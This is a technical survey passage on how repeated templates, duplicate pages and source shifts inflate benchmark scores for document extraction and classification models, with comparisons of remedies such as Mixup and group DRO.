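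## Templates shared by training and test sets

A model that has learned where one supplier prints the total will also find it on that supplier's next invoice if the template is the same. In many benchmarks, the training and test pages share templates because they come from the same companies and forms. To measure performance on new templates, researchers use a template-separated split, which puts all pages with the same template in either the training set or the test set.

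The effect on the test score depends on how common familiar templates are. Suppose a share *s* of the test pages has a template from the training set, and the model is *g* points more accurate on those pages than on the rest. Then

score on all test pages − score on pages with new templates = *s* × *g*

If 40% of the test pages use templates from the training set and the model scores 15 points higher on them than on the rest, the overall test score is 6 points too high as an estimate of performance on new templates. A small difference between the overall score and the score on new templates can mean that the model hardly depends on templates, or just that few test pages repeat one from the training set.

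### Receipts and forms

In *Information Redundancy and Biases in Public Document Information Extraction Benchmarks*, Laatiri, Ratnamogan and colleagues (2023) looked for repeated templates in SROIE and FUNSD, the receipts and forms from the previous section. They grouped the receipts by business, because receipts from one business share a layout, name and address. The groups ranged from 1 to 76 receipts.

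For the forms, they compared the printed questions, such as "Name" or "Date":

overlap(A, B) = number of questions on both forms / number of questions on the form that has more

The threshold for a shared template was set at 0.7, after the groups produced by several values were compared with groups made by hand. If one form has 10 questions, another has 12, and 9 are the same, the overlap is 9/12 = 0.75, so the two count as one template. Dividing by the larger number prevents a short form from matching a long one just because the long one includes all its questions.

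In the official splits, 75% of SROIE's test receipts had a template that also occurred in training, as did 16% of FUNSD's test forms (8 of 50). Laatiri and colleagues then made new splits in which no template occurred in both the training and test sets, and retrained the same models. The table shows F1 for the base-size versions.

| Model | SROIE, official | SROIE, separated | FUNSD, official | FUNSD, separated |
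|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 92.47 | 81.00 | 61.03 | 55.25 |
| RoBERTa | 93.90 | 86.05 | 80.64 | 78.71 |
| LayoutLM | 94.57 | 84.80 | 86.07 | 85.88 |
| LiLT | 95.41 | 89.38 | 87.41 | 84.76 |
| LayoutLMv2 | 96.14 | 87.92 | 88.14 | 88.61 |
| LayoutLMv3 | 95.11 | 87.86 | 88.81 | 89.07 |

On the receipts, every model's score fell by between 6 and 11.5 points. LayoutLM scored slightly higher than RoBERTa on the official split but lower on the separated one. On the forms, LayoutLMv2's score did not fall.

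The difference in the share of repeated templates explains much of the contrast between SROIE and FUNSD. If LayoutLMv2's whole 8.2-point loss on SROIE came from familiar templates, its advantage on those receipts was about 11 points (8.2 / 0.75). With FUNSD's share of 16%, the same advantage would add only 1.8 points to the score, and random variation can easily hide a difference that small on about 50 forms.

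Receipts from the same business have the same company name and address, which are two of the four fields the model has to extract, so it can reuse answers from training. Copies of a hospital application share their questions but contain different patients' answers. FUNSD's largest group also has only 4 forms, so a model has little opportunity to learn any one design.

BERT fits this account less well. The same calculation predicts a loss of 2.4 points on FUNSD, but BERT lost 5.8. Because BERT doesn't take coordinates as input, it may depend more on recognizing the exact wording of questions that appeared in its training data.

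Laatiri and colleagues give only overall scores. Separate scores for the date and total, which change from receipt to receipt, would show how much of the drop in scores on SROIE came from memorized names and addresses and how much from familiar layouts.

### Few templates in training, or many

*VRDU* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark with separate tests for seen and unseen templates. One part contains 1,915 registration forms that agents of foreign organizations filed with the US government. The forms follow three templates, and the model must extract six fields, such as the registrant's name and the filing date.

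In the single-template test, all training and test pages have the same design. The mixed test has the same set of designs on both sides. In the unseen test, the model trains on two designs and has to read the third. With 200 training documents, the F1 scores were:

| Model | Single template | Mixed templates | Unseen template |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutLM | 90.5 | 87.9 | 70.5 |
| LayoutLMv2 | 91.4 | 89.2 | 72.0 |
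| LayoutLMv3 | 90.9 | 89.8 | 62.6 |
| FormNet | 92.1 | 90.5 | 77.3 |

FormNet, which links neighboring words into a graph, had the smallest drop from the mixed to the unseen tests. Wang and colleagues describe the drop as 13 to 17 points, but that range excludes LayoutLMv3, which dropped 27.

On the benchmark's other part, 641 invoices and receipts for political television advertising, the same four models lost less than one point on unseen templates. (The loss is about three points in the running text, which doesn't match the table.) These documents have many templates, so a rule that fits only one or two designs would fail on most of the training pages. On the registration forms, a model can fit nearly all its training pages by learning two designs separately. This difference is probably the main reason the loss was so much smaller on the advertising documents, although their templates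 may also resemble each other more.

The models trained on registration forms learned something that applied beyond the templates in their training set. When Wang and colleagues increased that set from 50 to 200 documents, LayoutLM's score on the unseen template rose from 55.9 to 70.5, even though the added pages used the same two templates as the original 50.

A year later, in *Lightweight Spatial Modeling for Combinatorial Information Extraction From Documents*, Dong, Deng and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on MIDV2020, a set of artificial identity documents from ten countries with one template per country. They split the documents first at random and then by country. Every model did worse on the country split, but the drop was smallest for their own small model, KNN-Former, which relates each piece of text mainly to its nearest neighbors on the page.

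On unseen countries, LayoutLM still had an F1 of 100 for the date of birth, but only 47.7 for last names and 15.1 for first names. This may be because a date of birth is usually the earliest date on the document, so a model can recognize it from the date itself. First and last names often look alike, and a model can tell them apart only by their labels or positions, which differ between countries. BERT, which doesn't use coordinates, scored 52.9 on first names. Dong and colleagues suggest that the models with coordinates had overfitted to the few training templates.

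They also added page coordinates to KNN-Former, which otherwise uses only relative positions, and retrained it on a more varied set with 265 templates. Its F1 fell from 90.8 to 86.3, although the coordinates had improved its performance in training. The tests on altered forms lacked a controlled comparison of relative and absolute position. This experiment comes close to one, but it covers only one small model and one dataset.

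### Language models on unseen templates

More recent work uses large language models that have not been trained on the benchmark. In *Problem Solved?* (2025), Colakoglu, Solmaz and Fürst gave such models the VRDU registration forms and a list of fields to extract, and fine-tuned two layout models for comparison. Their F1 scores allow small spelling differences, whereas many benchmarks require exact matches.

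| Model | Training on VRDU | Single template | Unseen template |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, OCR text | none | 0.798 | 0.788 |
| GPT-4o, page image | none | 0.902 | 0.897 |
| Qwen2.5-vision, page image | none | 0.890 | 0.891 |
| ERNIE-Layout | fine-tuned | 0.663 | 0.397 |
| LayoutLMv3 | fine-tuned | 0.603 | 0.194 |

The language models in the top three rows had no training pages and, in this comparison, no examples in the prompt, so the experiment made neither template more familiar to them than the other. They may also have seen both templates in pretraining, since the forms are public government filings. These rows therefore don't show that language models generalize to new templates.

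The rows are more useful as a control, because they show that the two sets of test documents are about equally hard. The large losses of the fine-tuned models must therefore come from their training. The size of those losses is less certain, because LayoutLMv3 scored far below the 90.9 and 62.6 that Wang and colleagues measured with 200 documents, and closer to their results with ten (72.5 and 21.2). Colakoglu and colleagues may have compared the language models with a poorly trained LayoutLMv3.

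For smaller models, reading the page correctly is a large part of the problem. Walser, Fadel Argerich and Fürst (2026), in *The Right Information Extraction Pipeline Depends on the Document*, tested models with up to 8 billion parameters on 500 of the registration forms. Replacing conventional OCR with a neural OCR system raised the share of exactly correct answers by 7 to 15 points for all but one of the general-purpose text models. None of these models had trained on the forms, so some errors on unfamiliar templates come from misread text rather than from the change of template.

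Walser and colleagues also tested Arctic-TILT, a layout model already fine-tuned on a set of contracts. Its answers were exact 92% of the time on those contracts and 65% on the registration forms, where two vision-language models trained on neither set did better. The two sets differ in document type and fields as well as template, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the template.

A classifier's precision can fall on new templates even when the document type stays the same. An earlier system for Spanish electricity invoices classified each word from the words around it, using a support vector machine, a classifier much simpler than a neural network. *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (Gómez and Sánchez, 2026) reports that the system's precision was 91.86% on templates from its training set and 67.20% on new ones, even though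 it used only the text of the invoices.

Gómez and Sánchez then gave Gemini 1.5 Pro three example invoices in its prompt and tested it on invoices with other templates. Its best F1 was 97.61%, and a smaller model, Mistral-small, reached 96.11%. Prompts without examples scored more than 19 points below the best ones. The examples helped even though their layouts were different, perhaps by showing which of several similar fields to extract and in what format. The advantage over the older system is only approximate, because the invoices are artificial and precision and F1 are different measures.

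### Duplicates in RVL-CDIP

These studies all concern field extraction. For document types, the evidence comes from Larson and Leach, who searched RVL-CDIP for test pages with a duplicate in the training set. They counted two scans of the same page, and also two pages with the same template and different entries, such as purchase orders for different goods. Ordinary duplicate finders miss many of these pairs because they look for nearly identical images. Larson and Leach used a more tolerant method:

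1. Turn every page into a vector with CLIP and, for each test page, find the ten training pages with the most similar vectors.
2. Detect distinctive points in both images and count how many match.
3. Compare the OCR texts, giving credit for long passages in common.
4. Accept the pair if at least 100 points match and the text similarity is at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

On 1,472 hand-judged pairs, the method made no false matches and found 82.9% of the true ones. It matched 35.2% of the test pages, but the real share is probably higher because the method misses some true matches. Larson and colleagues had reported about the same figure in *Revising RVL-CDIP*.

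The rate is 82.2% for specifications and 61.6% for questionnaires, but only 7.0% for emails and 4.0% for handwritten pages. Companies reuse standard forms, while handwritten pages rarely share a template. The text condition may also miss some handwritten duplicates because OCR is unreliable on handwriting. The validation set's overall rate, 35.4%, is almost the same as the test set's, so a new random split would not solve the problem.

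The next table compares accuracy on all test pages with accuracy on the 25,923 pages without a detected duplicate, using the original labels. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | All test pages | Without duplicate | With duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 90.9% | 87.7% | 96.8% |
| BERT | 92.3% | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| LayoutLMv3 | 94.8% | 93.0% | 98.1% |
| Linear classifier on word counts | 88.9% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
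| SigLIP, zero-shot | 56.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% |

Leaving out the duplicates lowers the trained models' accuracy by 1.8 to 4.2 points. The drop looks modest because most test pages have no duplicate. ResNet-50's error rate is nearly four times as high on pages without a duplicate as on pages with one.

Standard forms might be easier to classify, so Larson and Leach again used zero-shot models as a control. Leaving out the duplicates changed the scores of the five models from the ID-code test by −0.6 to +1.4 points. Larson and Leach conclude that the remaining pages are no harder to classify.

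The results for their four large language models make this less clear. Llama 4 Maverick lost 2.3 points and Mistral 7B slightly more, about as much as some of the trained models, while Qwen 3 gained a little. Wrong labels account for part of the losses, since 13.1% of pages without a duplicate have a wrong or doubtful label, compared with 9.4% of pages with one.

With corrected labels in both training and testing, leaving out the duplicates still lowers the trained models' scores by 0.9 points (LayoutLMv3) to 3.1 points (the linear classifier). This corresponds to an advantage of roughly 2.5 to 8.5 points on the duplicated pages. Larson and Leach attribute all of it to the duplicates in training. But on corrected test labels, leaving out the duplicates also changes the zero-shot models' scores, by between a loss of 1.5 points and a gain of 2.8. The zero-shot control is therefore too imprecise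 to confirm an effect as small as LayoutLMv3's, though it gives little reason to doubt that duplicates helped the linear classifier.

### Shortcut or unfamiliar material

A lower score on new pages doesn't prove that a model used a shortcut, even when the pages are no harder in themselves. The model may lack knowledge that the new template requires. On one of VRDU's advertising documents, FormNet failed to extract the TV station because the page used the label "Station", which was new to it. A person who had learned the task from the same examples would have understood the label, but FormNet may have failed more because it had learned few labels than because it had learned a rule about page design.

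Altered pages show more clearly than new templates why a model's performance drops. When Xue and colleagues swapped fields on invoices, for example, unfamiliar wording couldn't explain LayoutLM's drop. New templates change wording, layout and fonts together, which makes the cause harder to identify, but they give a better estimate of how much performance will drop in use.

The duplicates in RVL-CDIP cause two problems. A second scan of a test page in the training set is label leakage, and a model can memorize it without learning anything about templates. A form with different entries is closer to a shortcut, because the model recognizes a design that recurs in the archive. Larson and Leach don't report separate accuracies for the two kinds of duplicate. For an office that receives the same forms every year, a test set without familiar templates would underestimate the classifier's accuracy.

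Larson and Leach removed duplicates only from the test set. A cleaner experiment would keep the test pages fixed and change the training set. Researchers could remove every training page that shares a template with a test page, add the same number of other pages of the same type, and retrain. Any drop in performance would then measure the benefit of familiar templates, because the difficulty of the test pages would not change.

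To find out whether repeated templates also discourage a model from learning more general rules, researchers could train one model on many copies of a few templates and another on the same number of pages with few repeats. They would need to test both on a third set of pages, with templates found in neither training set. If the second model did better, the reason could be that it relied less on particular designs or that it had seen a wider range of wording. Training both models on pages with the same wording and varying only the layout would distinguish these explanations.

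## Classifying documents from other sources

The documents an office classifies may differ from the training archive in printing, subject matter and decade as well as in template. Measuring the effect of these differences requires pages of the same types from other sources, and RVL-CDIP had no public test set of this kind until 2022.

### RVL-CDIP-N and RVL-CDIP-O

Larson, Lim and colleagues (2022) built two test sets for *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Performance on Document Image Classifiers*. RVL-CDIP-N contains 1,002 pages of the document types in RVL-CDIP. RVL-CDIP-O contains pages outside those types, such as court documents, sheet music, timelines and schedules. The pages come from Google and Bing searches and from DocumentCloud, a public repository with many government records obtained through freedom-of-information requests.

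The researchers first studied many RVL-CDIP pages to learn the dataset's unwritten labeling rules. For example, a handwritten letter counts as "handwritten" rather than "letter". They then accepted only clear examples of each type. As in RVL-CDIP, they used first pages, converted them to grayscale and scaled the longer side to 1,000 pixels.

About 65% of the DocumentCloud documents and 95% of those from web searches are born digital, whereas the pages of RVL-CDIP are scans of paper. Most pages in RVL-CDIP-N date from after 2006, hardly any are about tobacco, and none has an ID code or a duplicate in the training set.

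RVL-CDIP-N covers only 12 of the 16 types, because the researchers found too few examples of advertisements, file folder covers, presentations and scientific reports. A classifier can still choose these four types, but those predictions will always be wrong. The number of examples of each remaining type ranges from 33 for emails to 184 for resumes. For a model that classifies two thirds of the pages correctly, the margin of error for overall accuracy is about 3 percentage points either way, and a single email changes the accuracy for emails by 3 points.

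### How far accuracy falls

Larson and Leach tested their models on RVL-CDIP-N in 2026. The table shows selected models trained on the original labels and on pages with ID codes, along with two zero-shot models.

| Model | Input | Benchmark test set | RVL-CDIP-N | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | image | 89.3% | 61.4% | −27.9 |
| ResNet-50 | image | 90.9% | 66.6% | −24.3 |
| DiT | image | 92.8% | 71.2% | −21.6 |
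| Donut | image | 95.2% | 78.9% | −16.3 |
| BERT | text | 92.3% | 86.6% | −5.7 |
| RoBERTa | text | 92.5% | 88.8% | −3.7 |
| LayoutLM | text and positions | 93.4% | 91.0% | −2.4 |
| LayoutLMv3 | text, positions and image | 94.8% | 83.7% | −11.1 |
| SigLIP 2, zero-shot | image | 54.0% | 93.1% | +39.1 |
| Jev, zero-shot | text | 67.0% | 84.8% | +17.8 |

The seven image models that Larson and Leach trained lost between 21.6 and 27.9 points. SigLIP 2, which was not trained on RVL-CDIP, did better on the new pages than any of them.

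All the zero-shot models scored much higher on RVL-CDIP-N than on the benchmark, so the new pages seem easier to classify. The trained models' drops in score, including those of the text models, therefore probably understate how poorly these models transfer. But the zero-shot models may have scored higher partly because the new pages are more like the web pages and images they were trained on.

Wrong labels explain only a small part of SigLIP 2's low benchmark score, which rises to 58.7% with corrected test labels. The archive's filing conventions also matter. Larson and Leach gave four language models the names of the document types, either alone or with definitions based on RVL-CDIP's contents, which count check stubs as "budget", for example. The definitions raised Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy by 6.2 points on the benchmark but only 0.5 on RVL-CDIP-N. Qwen 3 gained 1.3 points on the benchmark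 and lost 3.8 on RVL-CDIP-N. Ordinary dictionary definitions made almost no difference to Maverick's benchmark score, so its gain came from information about this archive.

Versions of the same model can also differ more in accuracy on new sources than on the benchmark. In 2022, Larson and colleagues measured 78.6% accuracy on RVL-CDIP-N for the published version of DiT, which scored 93.3% on the benchmark. The DiT that Larson and Leach trained scored almost the same on the benchmark but 7.4 points lower on RVL-CDIP-N.

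### Four ways of training the same models

To find out what causes the losses, Larson and Leach trained each model in four ways: on original or corrected labels, and with or without ID codes on the pages. The table shows accuracy on RVL-CDIP-N.

| Model | Original labels, with codes | Original labels, no codes | Corrected labels, with codes | Corrected labels, no codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 61.4% | 59.9% | 73.1% | 70.2% |
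| SqueezeNet | 66.4% | 63.0% | 76.4% | 73.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 66.6% | 63.6% | 78.1% | 76.7% |
| DiT | 71.2% | 71.4% | 86.9% | 84.2% |
| BERT | 86.6% | 86.4% | 91.7% | 91.6% |
| RoBERTa | 88.8% | 87.8% | 92.5% | 93.4% |
| LayoutLM | 91.0% | 90.0% | 96.7% | 96.6% |
| LayoutLMv3 | 83.7% | 85.6% | 97.2% | 96.1% |

With the original labels, removing the codes from training changed accuracy by between −3.4 and +2.2 points across all 13 retrained models. No image model gained more than 0.2 points. With corrected labels, all seven image models scored 1.4 to 3.3 points lower without the codes.

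Correcting the labels had a much larger effect. It raised the image models' accuracy by 10.0 to 15.7 points on RVL-CDIP-N, but by at most 4.0 points on the benchmark. The correction also removed about 7% of the training pages, mostly because they fit no document type or more than one, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of better labels from that of dropping confusing pages.

Much of the improvement comes from handwritten pages, which make up 17.6% of RVL-CDIP-N but only about 6% of the benchmark. LayoutLMv3 correctly classified 16% to 31% of them in three runs trained on the original labels, and 93% after training on corrected labels. This increase accounts for about 12 of the 13.4 points it gained.

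Giving all 12 types equal weight reduces the influence of handwriting. By this measure, LayoutLMv3 trained on the original labels loses 4.8 points on the new source instead of 11.1. The image models still lose 16.1 to 26.4 points, and correcting the labels improves them by 7.5 to 9.6 points. Much of their loss therefore has causes other than handwriting.

Nearly all the ID codes on the benchmark's handwritten pages have the same format, so most of these pages probably come from one company's files. This may be why handwriting transfers so badly. The label review found about 1,770 other handwritten pages labelled as different types, most often "scientific report", "budget" and "letter". A network trained on the original labels may therefore have learned to classify only that one company's handwritten pages as handwritten. Moving the others to the right type would have made the examples more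 varied, but nobody has tested this explanation separately.

### Why removing a proven shortcut may not help

The erasure tests showed that image models use the codes, yet training without the codes did not help them on new sources. These results are compatible because pages in RVL-CDIP-N have no codes, so a model that relies on them loses a cue but isn't misled by a wrong one. On the benchmark, the image models lost 3.1 to 4.8 points without this cue. If the effect is about the same size on new pages, it explains only 13% to 22% of each model's drop in performance there.

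Retraining without the codes might still recover those few points, but only if the model replaces them with something that works elsewhere. Suppose an archive has three independent cues. The stamp indicates the correct type 95% of the time, the general look of the page 93% and the wording 90%. At a new source there are no stamps, and the look is right only half the time. The log-odds for the look are ln(0.93/0.07) = 2.59 and those for the wording are 2.20, so the best rule for the archive follows the look whenever the two conflict:

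| Cues available in training | Accuracy at the new source |
|---|---|
| Stamp, look and wording | 50% |
| Look and wording | 50% |
| Wording only | 90% |

Removing the stamp doesn't help here because the page's look is enough to mislead the model. Erasing real ID codes may not help either, for a similar reason. A code indicates which company's files a page came from, but the company's forms, typewriters and photocopiers may leave other marks that do the same, and these remain after the code is erased.

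This doesn't explain why the image models with corrected labels got slightly worse without codes, though they may have learned to rely on the white rectangles instead.

Training without the stamped codes could help much more on another law firm's files, where the stamps would mislead the classifier. RVL-CDIP-N can't be used to test this because its documents don't have these stamps.

### What could explain the remaining gap

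With corrected labels, image models still score 9.0 to 19.7 points lower on RVL-CDIP-N than on the benchmark. The gap is 4.0 points for BERT and 3.5 for RoBERTa, and at most 0.3 for LayoutLM and LayoutLMv3.

Image classifiers trained on old scans may do worse on documents from other sources because those documents look different. OCR turns a typewritten "invoice" and a digital one into the same word, but an image model receives two different pictures. Larson and colleagues tested part of this idea in 2022 by adding artificial scanner noise to RVL-CDIP-N. If the lack of noise were the only problem, accuracy should have risen. Most models changed by less than two points in either direction, and DiT fell from 78.6% to 70.6%. Noise alone therefore doesn't seem to be the explanation, though artificial noise may differ from that of the tobacco scans, and adding it leaves modern fonts and page designs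 unchanged.

Repeated templates may also contribute. The six models tested in 2022 correctly classified only 11% to 41% of the specifications in RVL-CDIP-N, and specifications are the document type with the most duplicates between the benchmark's training and test pages. But the models also did badly on handwritten pages, which have very few duplicates. The contribution of duplicates to the gap is unknown without models retrained on pages free of them.

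In the most informative comparison, Larson and Leach passed each page through a network already trained on other images, then trained only a linear classifier on the image features it produced. All three versions in the table used the same RVL-CDIP pages with corrected labels and no text.

| Source of the image features | Benchmark test set | RVL-CDIP-N |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on photographs | 82.3% | 62.1% |
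| CLIP | 93.8% | 88.3% |
| SigLIP | 95.6% | 95.6% |

The gap disappears with SigLIP's features, so neither working from images nor training the final classifier on tobacco documents is enough to cause it. Leaving the network unchanged is not enough to prevent it, since the version with features from photographs loses 20 points.

Pretraining seems to matter more. Six of the seven image models were pretrained on photographs, and DiT on the tobacco archive itself, so they had little chance to learn how documents vary elsewhere. SigLIP learned from images and captions across the web. It may have trained on some of the public pages in RVL-CDIP-N, though probably not on their document-type labels. The networks also differ in size and training method, so this evidence suggests that broad pretraining helps but doesn't isolate its effect. Fine-tuning all of SigLIP on RVL-CDIP would show whether training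 on one archive can bring the gap back.

In *Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Document Image Classification with Vision Language Models*, Jungo and Fischer (2025) adapted Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, a model that reads both images and text, using 1,600 RVL-CDIP page images. They left its image network unchanged and trained small additions to its language model.

One version learned directly from the correct answers. The other used reinforcement learning, in which it wrote several responses per page and training favored those that earned more reward for naming the correct document type and following the required format.

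| Training method | Benchmark test pages | RVL-CDIP-N |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 85.62% | 94.23% |
| Reinforcement learning | 77.50% | 96.21% |

Jungo and Fischer conclude that reinforcement learning generalizes better, but its lead on RVL-CDIP-N is only about 20 pages, and they mention that training was unstable. The comparison also leaves out the untuned model, so the high scores may mostly reflect what it could already do. Still, both tuned versions did better on the new source than on the benchmark, which shows that training on images from this archive does not always lead to poor transfer.

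### Rejecting documents that fit no type

An office also receives documents that fit none of the classifier's types. The classifier has to choose a type anyway, so a common safeguard is to send low-confidence pages to a person. The usual measure of confidence is the maximum softmax probability, which is the highest of the type probabilities *p*ᵢ from the first section:

confidence = maxᵢ *p*ᵢ

If this value is below a threshold *t*, the program sets the page aside. A higher threshold catches more unsuitable documents but also rejects more pages that the classifier should handle.

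AUC, which Larson and Leach also used in the ID-code tests, needs no fixed threshold. It is the share of pairs in which a page of a known type has a higher confidence than an outside page. Suppose three pages of known types have confidences of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.70, and two outside pages have 0.95 and 0.60. The known page has the higher confidence in four of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.67. Perfect separation gives 1, and random confidence gives 0.5.

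Larson and Leach used 2,915 pages from RVL-CDIP-O as the outside documents, although the 2022 paper counts 3,415 pages in this set. They converted the released color images to grayscale, because color alone would have identified the outside pages. They then compared these pages with the benchmark's test pages and with RVL-CDIP-N. The trained models in the table used the original labels.

| Model | AUC, benchmark vs. outside pages | AUC, RVL-CDIP-N vs. outside pages |
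|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.874 | 0.624 |
| VGG-16 | 0.889 | 0.661 |
| DiT | 0.895 | 0.733 |
| Donut | 0.909 | 0.793 |
| BERT | 0.859 | 0.841 |
| LayoutLM | 0.861 | 0.834 |
| LayoutLMv3 | 0.893 | 0.827 |
| SigLIP 2, zero-shot | 0.673 | 0.916 |

In the first comparison, the accepted pages are old tobacco scans and the outside pages are mostly modern. Image models seem to recognize unsuitable documents well, but they can separate the two groups by appearance rather than by whether they were trained on those document types. Using RVL-CDIP-N removes this difference because both groups look unlike the tobacco scans, and the image models' AUC drops sharply. The AUC of BERT and LayoutLM, which don't use the page's appearance, hardly changes.

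SigLIP 2 shows the opposite pattern, presumably because its confidence is low on the old scans, many of which it misclassifies. The pattern is weaker when confidence is measured with the energy score, which combines all the logits instead of using only the highest probability.

Suppose an office receives 900 pages of known types, resembling those in RVL-CDIP-N, and 100 pages of other types, resembling those in RVL-CDIP-O. If it sets ResNet-50's threshold to keep 95% of the known pages, the program would set aside 45 pages it should have classified and only 7 or 8 of the 100 unsuitable ones. If the known pages came from the benchmark instead, the same procedure would catch about 33 of the unsuitable pages. Even the best of the 13 trained models in this comparison accepts about 59% of RVL-CDIP-O pages at a threshold that keeps 95% of RVL-CDIP-N.

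High confidence is a poor sign that the predicted document type is correct. VGG-16's average confidence on RVL-CDIP-N was 93%, but it classified only 67% of the pages correctly. Its average confidence was still 88% on pages that belonged to none of the types it could choose.

Correcting the training labels raised the image models' AUC on the harder comparison by 0.08 to 0.10, to between 0.70 and 0.79. In a separate set of runs, models trained on corrected labels became more confident on both RVL-CDIP-N and the outside pages. The separation improved mainly because confidence rose more on RVL-CDIP-N, so the models had not learned to reject unsuitable documents. Removing the ID codes from training changed AUC by at most 0.016.

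Larson and Leach also gave four language models an explicit "none of the above" option. Depending on the prompt, Qwen 3 rejected 51% to 64% of the outside pages and Llama 4 Maverick rejected 3% to 8%. Larson and Leach didn't measure how often the models rejected suitable pages with this option, so a higher rate may only reflect a greater tendency to reject any page.

### Other test sets

To create unfamiliar documents, He and colleagues also warped RVL-CDIP pages or replaced their backgrounds with photographs, in addition to the text and layout changes described earlier. Keeping the original documents and their types makes it easier to tell which change caused an error, but doesn't reproduce the variety of a new source.

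*A Critical Analysis of Document Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Gu, Ming and colleagues, 2023) left four RVL-CDIP types out of training and used them, along with scientific posters and shop receipts, as documents the model should reject. Pages from the four omitted types still come from the tobacco archive, so a model cannot rely on a modern appearance to reject them. This makes them a useful complement to RVL-CDIP-O.

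Sheikh, Sinha and colleagues (2025) assembled a much larger set in *ZOD*, with about 38,000 images in ten types. Five types overlap with RVL-CDIP and five are meant to be new. The set shares fewer types with RVL-CDIP than RVL-CDIP-N does, but its size would allow more precise estimates for each shared type.

Larson and Leach object that some of the supposedly new documents in these sets belong to RVL-CDIP's types. RVL-CDIP puts receipts under "budget" and business cards, one of the new types in *ZOD*, under "resume". A classifier that confidently labels a business card as a resume is following the benchmark's convention, but a rejection test would count this as an error. Such tests need written definitions of the types, which RVL-CDIP did not have when Gu, Sheikh and their colleagues built their sets.

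## Training methods meant to reduce shortcut use

Correcting the labels and erasing the ID codes change the training data, but many other remedies change how the network learns. Researchers developed most of these on photographs, and the papers that introduce them report no results for document-type classifiers. The exceptions are two general-purpose algorithms that He and colleagues tried on LayoutLMv3 as part of Do-GOOD.

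### Two algorithms tested on document models

Mixup trains a network on blends of two examples. It draws a random λ between 0 and 1 and combines both the inputs and the labels:

*x* = λ*x*₁ + (1 − λ)*x*₂  and  *y* = λ*y*₁ + (1 − λ)*y*₂

He and colleagues blended the vectors for text, layout and image inside the model, not the pages themselves. A blend of 70% invoice and 30% letter gets the label "70% invoice, 30% letter".

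Deep CORAL takes pages from two sources and adds a penalty if the covariances of the network's features differ between them, meaning that the features vary together in different ways. Neither algorithm requires information about the cue. The table shows accuracy on RVL-CDIP, averaged over five runs.

| Test pages | Ordinary training | Deep CORAL | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.4% | 95.1% | 94.7% |
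| Words altered | 89.3% | 89.2% | 89.9% |
| Layout changed | 81.1% | 76.6% | 78.7% |
| Photograph as background | 36.3% | 37.8% | 40.4% |
| Page warped | 85.0% | 86.2% | 87.1% |

Elsewhere, the paper gives 86.3% as the score for ordinary training on pages with a photograph as background. The 36.3% figure is more plausible, because if 86.3% were correct, both algorithms would have lowered the score by more than 45 points.

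Both algorithms helped a little when the page looked different and hurt when the layout changed. On 50 real forms unlike those in FUNSD, Mixup raised F1 from 57.9 to 61.2. None of these tests isolates a cue such as an ID code, so they don't show whether the model relied less on any particular shortcut.

### Ordinary regularization

Regularization keeps a network from fitting its training pages too closely. It is a remedy for overfitting rather than for shortcut learning.

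Weight decay, the most common form of regularization, adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the training loss. This can favor a shortcut. Suppose a network's stamp detector outputs 2 and its wording detector outputs 1. Raising the log-odds by 4 takes a weight of 2 on the stamp detector, which adds 4λ to the loss, or a weight of 4 on the wording detector, which adds 16λ.

Dropout switches off random units during training so that the network can't depend on any one of them, but several units can detect the same stamp. Early stopping ends training before the network has fitted unusual examples, including pages where the stamp is misleading.

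In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues measured the effect on Waterbirds, a set of images made by pasting photographed birds onto landscapes. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, so a network can classify most images correctly by recognizing the background. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, which is the network's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it classifies worst.

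With the usual settings, a ResNet-50 scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. Increasing weight decay 10,000-fold lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.3%, and early stopping lowered it to 6.7%. Average accuracy stayed above 93% in both cases, so a developer who checked only the average would hardly have noticed the drop.

The evidence that dropout reduces shortcut use is weaker. BERT was trained with its usual dropout to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. It scored 82.5% on average but 65.7% on the worst group, because words like "never" usually signal a contradiction in the training data. Dropout did not remove this shortcut, though it may have weakened it.

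### Training for the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues' own remedy changes the training goal. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all examples. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) sorts the examples into groups and minimizes the average loss of the worst group:

min over θ of maxg [ (1/*n*g) Σ ℓ(θ; *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, *n*g is the number of examples in group *g*, the sum runs over those examples, and ℓ is the loss on one example. In practice, the algorithm gives more weight to groups that currently have a high loss.

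Suppose an archive has equal numbers of invoices and letters, and 95% of the invoices but only 5% of the letters have a stamp. The wording indicates the correct type 90% of the time, as in the two-cue example in the first section. Group DRO would use four groups: invoices with a stamp, invoices without one, letters with a stamp and letters without one. The table compares the loss (−ln of the probability given to the correct type) for the best rule that uses both cues and the best rule that uses wording alone.

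| Pages | Share | Stamp and wording | Wording alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices with a stamp, letters without | 95% | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| Invoices without a stamp, letters with | 5% | 1.54 | 0.33 |
| **Average loss** | | **0.12** | **0.33** |
| **Loss of the worst group** | | **1.54** | **0.33** |

Ordinary training prefers the rule with the stamp, and group DRO prefers the wording.

Group DRO can fail with a large network, which can memorize the few misleading pages and so bring the loss of every group close to zero. It therefore needs the strong regularization that did so much harm in ordinary training. On Waterbirds, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.6% with strong weight decay and 86.0% with early stopping. Without either, it still raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9%, but it brought no improvement on Sagawa and colleagues' face photographs. Their statement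 that group DRO brings no improvement without regularization is therefore too broad.

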